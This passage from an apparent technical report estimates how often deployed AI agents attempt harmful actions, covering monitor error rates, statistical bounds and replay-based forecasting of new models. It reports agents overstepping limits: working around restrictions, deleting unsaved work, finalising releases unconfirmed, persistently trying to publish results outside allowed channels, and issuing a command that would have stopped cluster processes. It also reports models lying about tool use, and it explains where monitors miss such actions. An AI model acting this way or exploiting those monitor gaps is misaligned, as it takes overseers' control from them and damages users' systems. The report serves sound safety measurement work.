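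Reading unflagged sessions is a slow way to check the monitor's sensitivity. The monitor misses about seven of the 35 attempts, so staff would have to read roughly 7,000 unflagged sessions to find one missed attempt. Companies can instead run the monitor on attempts they already know about, from past incidents or because they planted them.

The opposite error, flagging harmless actions, is why a count of flags can't stand in for a count of attempts. Take a million actions, of which 100 are attempts, or one in 10,000. Suppose the monitor has a sensitivity of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%:

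- It flags 83 of the 100 attempts.
- It also flags about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions.

There are 9,999 harmless actions for every harmful attempt, so even if a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 250, only about 2% of its flags are real.

In principle, an analyst could skip the reading and correct the flag count with a formula:

attempt rate = (flag rate − false positive rate)/(sensitivity − false positive rate)

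In the example, the monitor flags 0.40826% of actions, and the formula correctly returns one attempt in 10,000. But the result depends on knowing the false positive rate almost exactly. If the true rate is 0.39% instead of 0.4%, the same number of flags implies 2.2 attempts in 10,000, and if it is 0.41%, the formula gives a negative number of attempts. When attempts are this rare, people have to check the flags.

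That can be a lot of work. If the invented firm's sessions average 40 actions each, its sample contains 960,000 actions, and a false positive rate of 0.4% produces about 3,800 false alarms alongside the ten attempts. A second, more careful model could sort the flags first. Any real attempts it discarded would lower the overall sensitivity, so the firm would need to measure the two models' combined sensitivity.

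### When the sample contains no attempts

Suppose the firm reviews 10,000 sessions with a perfect monitor and finds no attempts. The true rate could be zero, or low enough that none occurred in a sample of this size. If each session has probability p of an attempt, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) for small p. Butler and Finelli use the same approximation for software failures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

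When a sample of n sessions contains no attempts, the usual upper bound on the rate per session, p, is the value at which such a sample would occur only one time in 20. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. For 10,000 sessions, that is three attempts per 10,000 sessions, or 15 a year across the firm's 50,000 sessions. If the monitor catches 80% of attempts, the bound rises to about 19 a year.

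The Jeffreys estimate for the same sample is 0.5/10,000, or 2.5 attempts a year. This is an average over the plausible rates and suits a LOPA calculation that uses best estimates elsewhere. The upper bound of 15 is better for showing that the rate is no higher than a given limit.

Ruling out lower rates takes far more evidence:

| Yearly attempts to rule out | Sessions needed with no attempt | Years of the firm's work |
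|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 150,000 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 million | 30 |
| 0.01 | 15 million | 300 |

Even the second row is optimistic, because few companies will run the same model in the same framework on the same work for three years.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

In 1993 two papers, one by Butler and Finelli at NASA and one by Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing could never show that software met the strictest safety requirements. Civil aircraft, for example, had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this requirement was reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

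Butler and Finelli consider a system that has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Engineers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once, and they would still learn very little about the rate from that single failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a clean record is likely to last. They start from a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. If a program has run for time t₀ without failing, the chance that it survives a further time t is:

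t₀/(t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so after 10,000 sessions without an attempt, there is an even chance that the next 10,000 will include at least one. The invented firm runs 10,000 sessions in about ten weeks.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults tend to take longer to find, and fixing them reduces the risk by less. Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. By the 130th, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that new average. Butler and Finelli extrapolated similar data for six programs and found that exposing the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

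A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. The same would apply to a company that rewrites its agent's instructions after each attempt. The new instructions may prevent the attempt that prompted them but make a different one more likely, and the record from before the change can't show whether this has happened.

Multiplying two larger rates is another way to get a very low one, but it works only if the failures are independent. Suppose an agent and a second agent that checks its plan each make a certain mistake once in 1,000 sessions. They would make it together once in a million sessions if their mistakes were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption on 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.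 Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, the same badly named database could mislead both agents.

These arguments apply to agents with some differences. Butler and Finelli's figures are so large partly because a flight control program handles ten inputs a second and has to get all of them right. They acknowledge that a slow system can be tested much faster than it runs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing for the same one-in-a-billion target. Agents are closer to this case because a developer can run thousands of simulated sessions at once, so fifteen million sessions would be expensive but would not take 300 years.

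In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible. They thought this shifted the doubt to whether the test setup is realistic and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. For agents, the monitor does this judging. If it never recognises a certain kind of attempt, 15 million clean sessions provide no more information about that kind than 10,000 do.

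These limits don't affect the invented firm's overall rate of 35 a year, which can be estimated from a few thousand sessions. They matter for the worst attempts, such as leaking all of a company's source code, which might occur once in several million sessions. For these, the analyst has only an upper bound, which depends on how many sessions someone has reviewed.

One way around the problem is to design the wider system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software, as Littlewood and Strigini discuss. They cite draft British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. LOPA suits this approach because a plant can reach a low harm frequency by adding independent protection layers, without claiming an implausibly low initiating event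 frequency.

### What earlier evidence can add

An analyst can use the prior to include what is already known about an agent. Suppose another company has reviewed 2,000 similar database jobs and found two attempts. If the invented firm treats those jobs as equivalent to its own, its estimate becomes (6.5 + 2)/(1,000 + 2,000), or about 7 attempts a year instead of 16 (before any correction for the monitor). That is a large change to base on another company's logs. If the firm gives the outside evidence a tenth of its weight, counting it as 0.2 attempts in 200 jobs, the estimate is about 14 a year.

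Choosing the weight takes judgement, because there is no accepted measure of how similar two companies' database jobs are. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about two pieces of software. The firm found six attempts of its own, but at the other company's rate it should have found about one. This gap suggests that the two companies' jobs, or their ways of counting, are different, and that the lower weight is safer.

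Earlier evidence helps least when the analyst must show that failures are very rare. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that must have a median time to failure of a million hours but can be tested for only 1,000. They ask what someone would have to believe before the test to accept, after seeing no failures, that the program meets the target. In one of their examples, the person must already think the program has a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this to 50%. Almost all the confidence comes from the prior, so the analyst needs separate evidence to support it.

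A good record with earlier products is one possible source. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product as an independent trial with an unknown chance of meeting its target. After n successes in n trials, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's last five models all met a target for attempts, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance of meeting it and a 1/7 chance of missing it. They consider even this optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways nobody has noticed.

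### Attempts that come in clusters

The Poisson model assumes that one attempt doesn't make another more likely. Agents often break this assumption. Some users give vaguer instructions or work on riskier systems, so their sessions produce more attempts. Tang and colleagues also found that a session with a misalignment episode was more likely than other sessions to be followed by another session with one. Within a single session, whatever provoked the first attempt may still be present and provoke another.

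Clustering doesn't bias the average, provided the sample is random, but it makes the average less certain. Suppose that two users account for all six attempts in the firm's database sample, with three each. The sample then contains two independent events instead of six. If every cluster has three attempts, the estimate is:

(2 + 0.5)/1,000 × 2,500 × 3 ≈ 19 a year

The 95% interval is now about 3 to 48, compared with 6 to 31 when the analyst treated the attempts as independent.

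Survey statisticians have a general rule for samples that include several sessions from each user. If each user contributes m sessions, and the correlation between sessions of the same user is ρ, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the sessions were independent. With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 1,000 sessions give about as much information as 513 independent ones. A firm can reduce this loss by sampling more users and reviewing fewer sessions from each.

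A shared model can cause clusters on a larger scale. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the methods banks use for loan losses to AI agents. A bank can usually rely on most of its borrowers not defaulting at once. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents built on the same model lack this protection, because a fault in the model affects them all at once. An average of 35 attempts a year could then mean two or three quiet years followed by a hundred attempts in a week. LOPA would give the same yearly frequency whether the attempts were spread out or clustered, but a reviewer who can handle one alarm every ten days might not cope with a hundred in a week.

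Clusters can also make other factors in the calculation wrong. Nagaraj and Lee note that an attack may make harmful actions more frequent, make them harder to detect and widen what the agent can reach, all at the same time. In their simulation, the expected loss is 2.1 times the result of averaging each factor separately and multiplying the averages. Attacks occur in 3% of episodes but account for 98% of the worst 1%. The parameters are illustrative, so the 2.1 isn't an estimate for any real company, but the result is another reason to calculate attacks as a separate scenario.

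### Longer sessions

A rate per session is valid only while sessions stay about the same length. Agents are taking on longer tasks, so the analyst needs some way to adjust. Nagaraj and Lee use a formula based on h, the chance of a harmful action at each step. If h is constant and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is:

1 − (1 − h)^T

Under the paper's formula, doubling the session length T raises this chance by less than a factor of two. If P is the chance for the original session, the chance for one twice as long is 1 − (1 − P)², or 2P − P², which is always less than 2P. The growth is almost exactly linear at small h and slows down in long sessions. The paper's statement that doubling T raises the chance "super-linearly at small h" is therefore wrong, because super-linear growth would more than double it.

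In the firm's database jobs, for example, roughly 0.8% of sessions include an attempt after the correction for the monitor. With 40 steps per session, h is about 0.0002.

| Steps in the session | Chance of at least one attempt | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80% | 0.008 |
| 80 | 1.59% | 0.016 |
| 400 | 7.7% | 0.08 |
| 4,000 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 8,000 | 80% | 1.6 |

The last column is the right one for LOPA, because an initiating event frequency counts every attempt, including repeat attempts in the same session. The average is h × T, so it doubles when the number of steps doubles. The middle column would be right only if the first attempt always ended the session.

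A constant h is a strong assumption, however. Suppose that nine-tenths of sessions have an h of zero and the rest have an h of 0.002. The average h is still 0.0002, and a session of 4,000 steps still averages 0.8 attempts. But the chance that a session contains any attempt falls from 55% to 10%, because all the attempts now occur in a tenth of the sessions.

Risk can also vary within a session. Littlewood and Strigini mention that flight control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. Similarly, if an agent's attempts come mainly at the deployment step, doubling the amount of editing before it does not double the session's risk.

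Attempts would grow faster than session length if h rose during the session. It might rise because the agent loses track of its early instructions or collects more credentials as it works. If h rose in proportion to the number of steps already taken, doubling the length of a session would quadruple the average number of attempts. An analyst can check whether h rises by comparing attempts per step in the early and late parts of long sessions.

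## What logs of deployed agents show

The invented firm could estimate 35 attempts a year because it had a count of confirmed attempts, a known number of sessions and a measured sensitivity for its monitor. Companies that run real agents have published some of these figures, but rarely all three for the same agents. An analyst can use most of the published figures only to set limits on the attempt rate, and has to check what each company counted and divided by.

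### Irreversible actions in a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the broadest sample, with 998,481 random tool calls from the company's public API, which thousands of customers use to connect their own software to its models. A Claude model classified each call from its context. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and 0.8% of all calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

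The 0.8% figure is closer to a measure of opportunities for harm than to a rate of harmful attempts, because it includes actions that users wanted as well as actions they didn't. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which some agents are deployed to do. The figure also misses some opportunities for harm, because without doing anything irreversible, an agent can run up a large bill or delete files that a backup will restore.

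If the invented firm's sessions average 40 tool calls and 0.8% of those calls are irreversible, its agents take 16,000 irreversible actions a year. Using that number as the initiating event frequency would overstate the firm's 35 attempts by a factor of more than 450.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose there are 1,000 coding sessions with 200 calls each and 1,000 customer service sessions with five calls each, and every session includes one irreversible action. Irreversible actions then make up 2,000 of the 205,000 calls, or about 1%. Customer service accounts for half the sessions and half the irreversible actions but only 2.4% of the calls. If customer service sessions doubled, the irreversible share of calls would rise to 1.4% with no change in how any agent behaved. Anthropic acknowledges this bias but has no reliable way to group API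 requests into sessions. Without that grouping, converting the 0.8% to a rate per session requires assuming a session length, as the calculation for the invented firm did.

With almost a million calls, sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points, but classification errors could matter much more. If the classifier mislabelled 0.4% of reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 0.8% of calls labelled irreversible would be wrong. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the calls, so they checked the classifier against internal data where they could. They also couldn't tell real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations.

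The method may be more useful to an analyst than the result. A company could have a model pick out the irreversible calls in its own logs, then have people check whether users had asked for them. If the model picked out 0.8% of calls, people would have to read 8,000 of every million.

### Tens of millions of runs at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model reads each conversation after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and assigns a category and a severity. People then review the suspicious cases. In five months the system covered tens of millions of runs, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system.

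"Tens of millions" is vague, so the table uses 10 million and 100 million runs as lower and upper limits. The first row uses the 3/n bound for a sample with no events.

| | If there were 10 million runs | If there were 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on top-severity events | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 100 million |
| Moderate alerts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The bound assumes that the monitor catches everything, and OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The bound for 10 million runs doubles to 6 in 10 million if the monitor catches half of top-severity events, and rises to 30 in 10 million if it catches one in ten.

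OpenAI reserves the top level for rare forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent pursues a plan of its own, so the level doesn't correspond to the worst harm in a LOPA scenario. An agent that deleted a production database by mistake might get a lower grade. The clean record is evidence about misaligned models, one of the four causes of attempts, but it is weak evidence about overeager agents or honest mistakes.

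The moderate alerts are more relevant because OpenAI found its agents too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task. If deliberate tests made up half the alerts, excluding them would lower the rate to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000 runs. Including any cases the monitor missed would raise the rate by an unknown amount.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence that it misses little. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. A monitor with sensitivity s flags all of n independent cases with probability s^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives a 95% lower confidence bound on sensitivity of 74% for 10 reports and 94% for 50. But the cases employees notice and report may also be the easiest for a monitor to catch.

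Less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, is unmonitored. Out of 10 million runs, that is at most about 10,000. One in ten of those runs would need to contain a moderate case to match the number in the monitored traffic. The gap therefore probably has little effect on the estimated rate of moderate cases, but a single serious event in an unmonitored run would mean the count of serious events is no longer zero.

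The five-month total also combines periods with different rates. After one incident, OpenAI found that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour, so it rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

### A model that kept trying

A rate measured on older models can stop applying when a new model is deployed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, added new tests, training and monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group.

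In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it also published them on a public site. Earlier models had given up when they ran into the restrictions on outside access, but this one kept trying for an hour. An attempt rate measured on the earlier models would have been too low for this one.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of such incidents or the number of runs, so its account isn't enough to estimate a rate. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, but calculating an upper bound on the rate would also require the number of runs.

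OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This suggests that the chance of an agent attempting a harmful action at each step can rise as a session goes on.

A developer's severity grade can also differ from the one a LOPA analyst would assign. In one incident, while OpenAI was testing the new safeguards, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on part of a computing cluster. The command timed out, and OpenAI counted the case as low severity. A LOPA analyst would count it as an attempt and grade it by what the command would have stopped.

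### Less than one completion in 10,000 at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), monitoring of the company's internal use found that in less than 0.01% of completions, Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions to achieve some version of what a user had asked for. The card for Claude Opus 5 also reports a rate below 0.01%, which Anthropic considered comparable to the rate for Mythos 5.

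A completion is a single response from the model, and a session contains many. At 40 completions per session, the limit is less than one case per 250 sessions, or fewer than 200 cases a year across the invented firm's 50,000 sessions. That limit is equally consistent with the firm's estimate of 35 cases and an estimate of one.

The figure includes actions that a safeguard stopped, as LOPA requires. In several of the card's examples, auto mode blocked the command and Anthropic still counted it. But getting around a restriction isn't always an attempt at serious harm. In some cases, a security check had malfunctioned and was blocking routine commands. The figure also wouldn't include an agent that deletes the wrong table without meeting any restriction.

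The monitored traffic also mixes real work with evaluations, in proportions that Anthropic doesn't give. If all the circumventions happened in real work, the upper limit on the rate there would be 0.02% if real work made up half the completions, and 0.1% if it made up a tenth. If evaluations provoked most of the cases, the rate in real work could be far below 0.01%.

Comparing models is even harder. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 bypasses restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did. It also thinks Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely to distort a user's wishes when instructing subagents, but warns that changes to its safeguards and instructions could explain this difference.

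### Damage that developers complained about

Public logs from outside the AI companies show a higher rate. Tang and colleagues found 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 sessions, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. Allowing for chance, the rate could be between one in 3,700 and one in 1,000. Another 1,361 episodes caused damage that was easy to reverse, or about one for every 15 sessions.

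In most of the 11 cases, the agent did more than it was allowed to do. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. Five of the 11 cases affected something outside the project.

These are completed harms, so attempts must have been more common. The study also misses any harm that the developer didn't complain about in the conversation, such as a deleted file that they restored. If the model that graded the episodes rated just one in 1,000 of the others too low, the correct count would be 27 instead of 11.

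The sample probably leans towards safer work. It covers developers who chose to publish their logs, and it underrepresents private projects and companies' internal systems, where most production databases are. *SWE-chat*, one of the study's two data sources, depends on developers installing a logging tool and saving its records to their projects. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that this biases *SWE-chat* towards successful outcomes.

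The rate of one in 1,900 is at least five times the rate of moderate alerts at OpenAI, but this doesn't show that outside developers' agents are more dangerous. A session in one dataset may contain much more work than a run in the other, and the two studies define severity differently.

Tang and colleagues also found that the overall rate of misalignment episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of developers' explicit constraints grew as a share of those episodes. Since most of the 11 serious cases involved an agent overstepping its authority, the fall in this rate is weak evidence that serious attempts are becoming less frequent too.

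*AgentLogs* is now a better public source, with hundreds of thousands of sessions by agents that run on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Each log contains the developer's request, the agent's actions and the outcome, so an analyst could apply the counting rules for attempts directly. *AIDev* has the code changes that agents proposed but not the logs those rules require, and *TraceLab* removes the prompts and tool inputs needed to judge what a user authorised or what a command would have done. The main limitation of *AgentLogs* is that every session runs in a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment created for that task, so a rate from these logs would probably be too low for agents that work on live systems.

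### Why shares of flagged sessions are not rates

Anthropic graded the severity of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Harmful actions of production-level severity or worse that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The share was lower in auto mode at every severity level.

These percentages are much too high to be rates for ordinary sessions. At 6.3%, the invented firm would have 3,150 serious harms a year. The flagged sessions are a small, suspicious subset, and the rate for all sessions depends on how small:

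harmful sessions / all sessions = (share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm) + harmful sessions missed / all sessions

Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in either mode. The table uses invented flag rates to show why this matters, and it leaves out missed sessions.

| Sessions flagged | Harmful manual sessions | Harmful auto mode sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 in both modes | 6.3 per 100,000 | 2.4 per 100,000 |
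| 1 in 1,000 manual, 3 in 1,000 auto | 6.3 per 100,000 | 7.2 per 100,000 |

In the second row, auto mode has the higher rate even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions contained harm. Safety systems may well flag auto mode sessions more often, because these sessions tend to run longer and give the systems more chances to flag something harmless. Each extra false alarm lowers the share of flagged sessions with real harm.

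Users who choose auto mode may also do different work from those who don't. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison was meant to show which form of approval prevents more harm, so it probably leaves out blocked attempts.

The comparison still favours auto mode, especially when considered with a separate experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. To turn the comparison into a rate, Anthropic would need to publish the number of sessions and flags in each mode, and grade a random sample of unflagged sessions to estimate how much harm goes unflagged.

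### How often a monitor is wrong

Auto mode's classifier is one of the few monitors with published error rates from real work. Anthropic measured its sensitivity at 83% and its false positive rate at 0.4%, the figures used in the earlier example of a million actions.

| Test material | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
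| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The classifier runs a fast filter on each action, then a slower stage with written reasoning on whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of overeager actions. Adding the second stage cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. A company that only wants to count attempts might do better to use the filter's flags and have people read a random sample of them, because a false alarm in an old log doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

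The 17% miss rate is nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. For the invented firm, that range would put the estimate between 31 and 40 attempts a year, a small uncertainty by the standards of LOPA.

A bigger concern is that the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so attempts that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the filter and to choose what information the classifier receives, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

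In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Its sensitivity is therefore probably lower when users give vague instructions, which is also when agents take more overeager actions.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

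The false positive rate is also uncertain. It corresponds to about 40 blocked calls out of 10,000, so the true rate could be between 0.29% and 0.54%, a range far too wide for estimating attempts from flags alone. If one of the 40 blocked calls had been a real attempt, the false positive rate would barely change, but the estimated attempt rate would be about one in 10,000 calls.

### Blocked actions at Gusto

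Gusto, a payroll software company, uses auto mode for its engineers' work. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". A blocked action is not necessarily a harmful attempt, so the 10% figure should not be read as the share of sessions that contain one.

False alarms alone could produce the same figure. If a session has n checked calls and all of them are harmless, the chance of at least one false block is:

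1 − (1 − 0.004)^n

| Checked calls in a session | Chance of at least one false block |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 25 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 33% |

A session with 25 checked calls is plausible. Auto mode skips the classifier for reading files and for editing them within the project, but checks most shell commands and web requests. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of *SWE-chat* that covered more than 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 per session. If Gusto's sessions are similar, 25 checked calls would be about four in ten of the calls in a session.

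The calculation assumes that the false positive rate is the same at Gusto as among Anthropic's employees, and that false blocks are independent. The result doesn't depend heavily on sessions being the same length. If half the sessions had no checked calls and half had 50, false blocks would still occur in 9.1% of sessions.

Some of Gusto's blocks may still have been correct. If one checked call in 10,000 is a real attempt and the classifier catches 83% of them, a session with 25 checked calls has about a 0.2% chance of a correct block, which is too small to notice in a figure of "about 10%". On those assumptions, roughly one in 50 of the sessions with a block would contain a real attempt, and a random sample of 300 such sessions would include about six on average.

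## Replaying recorded work with a new model

Logs show how often the old model attempted harmful actions, but a company needs the new model's rate before it switches. One way to forecast that rate is to take records of real work, cut each one off partway and let the new model continue from there. The records already contain the company's usual mix of tasks, so nobody has to invent tasks or guess which ones will lead to harmful attempts.

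OpenAI has published a detailed trial of this idea, which it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports how well the method forecast the behaviour of three ChatGPT models and whether it could work for coding agents.

### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

The method uses conversations with the current model to forecast how a candidate replacement will behave.

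1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The candidate writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model checks every response against a fixed description of each known kind. The share it marks is the forecast.
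5. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading to the candidate's real conversations and compares the two rates.

The candidate writes only one response per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. The limit could matter more for agents, because the old model did everything before the cut. A replay therefore can't show what the candidate would do with credentials it had collected itself an hour earlier.

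### How good the forecasts were

The study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven categories were mostly forbidden content, such as hate, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The categories didn't include destructive actions, and the sample excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

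Across the 20 categories and three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

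Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues predicted that replay would beat this simple forecast for GPT-5.4. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It helped mainly where behaviour changed. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
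|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but calculator hacking tripled too, to 21 times the predicted level.

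OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is too small to matter in LOPA. A 21-fold error is more than an order of magnitude, and in this case it made the new model look safer than it was.

Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's older tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over the three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right eight times, about as often as chance.

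Before release, an analyst can't know which rates will change, but can see which changes the replay predicts. Based on the paper's rounded figures, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the predicted direction was correct in 10 of them.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

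forecast / actual rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / actual rate)

The first ratio measures the change in conversations, and the second measures how much the replay environment differs from the real one. If one ratio is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel out.

The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replays generated responses through a different software pipeline from the one ChatGPT used. They have since fixed this.

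A company can measure this kind of error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with what the model really did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2 times for forbidden content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. To reduce the effect of such errors, the card compares one replay with another instead of comparing a replay with real traffic. An analyst can use the same idea to correct a forecast:

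new rate ≈ old model's actual rate × (new model's replayed rate / old model's replayed rate)

Multiplying the old model's estimated rate by the ratio of the new model's replay rate to the old model's cancels any bias that affects both models equally. For the nine categories of forbidden content that have all the necessary figures, this cuts the median error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.25. If the invented firm found that a new model made half as many attempts in replay as the old one, it would lower its estimate from 35 attempts a year to about 18. The firm couldn't check whether the work itself had changed until people had started using the new model.

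Rates also drift while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in weekly rates within a deployment was larger than the median variation between one model and the next, although the largest variations were between models. Changes that OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of the weekly drift. An analyst who compares last quarter's logs with this quarter's could mistake ordinary drift for the effect of a new model. Replaying both models on the same recent work avoids this problem.

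### Simulating an agent's tools

A single agent run can include hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files, databases and websites that keep changing. Restoring all of these to their state at the time of the run is often impractical. If OpenAI connected an unreleased model to the live systems instead, the model could delete real data or leak real secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses. They gave this simulator four aids:

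- **The original run.** If the candidate makes the same call as the old model, the simulator can return the recorded result. This also reproduces temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator has a copy in an isolated container, where it can actually run commands that don't need a network.
- **A database of past calls and responses.** This shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
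- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

The simulator was tested on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw the opening of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

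A realistic simulation can still give the wrong rate for rare actions. If one simulated run in 1,000 contained an obvious flaw, the judge's score would fall only from 50% to 49.95%. But if each flaw provoked a harmful action, the simulation would add 100 harmful actions per 100,000 runs, which could be several times the true rate. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs gives more direct evidence. OpenAI said the misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

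Attempts are easier to simulate than harm. An attempt is complete once the agent issues the command, so the simulator doesn't need to invent a believable response to a deletion, for example. It does need to be realistic up to that point, which is hardest when the new model takes a very different route from the old one, because the recorded run is then of little help. An unusually persistent or reckless model may be the most likely to take such a route.

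### Replays in OpenAI's system cards

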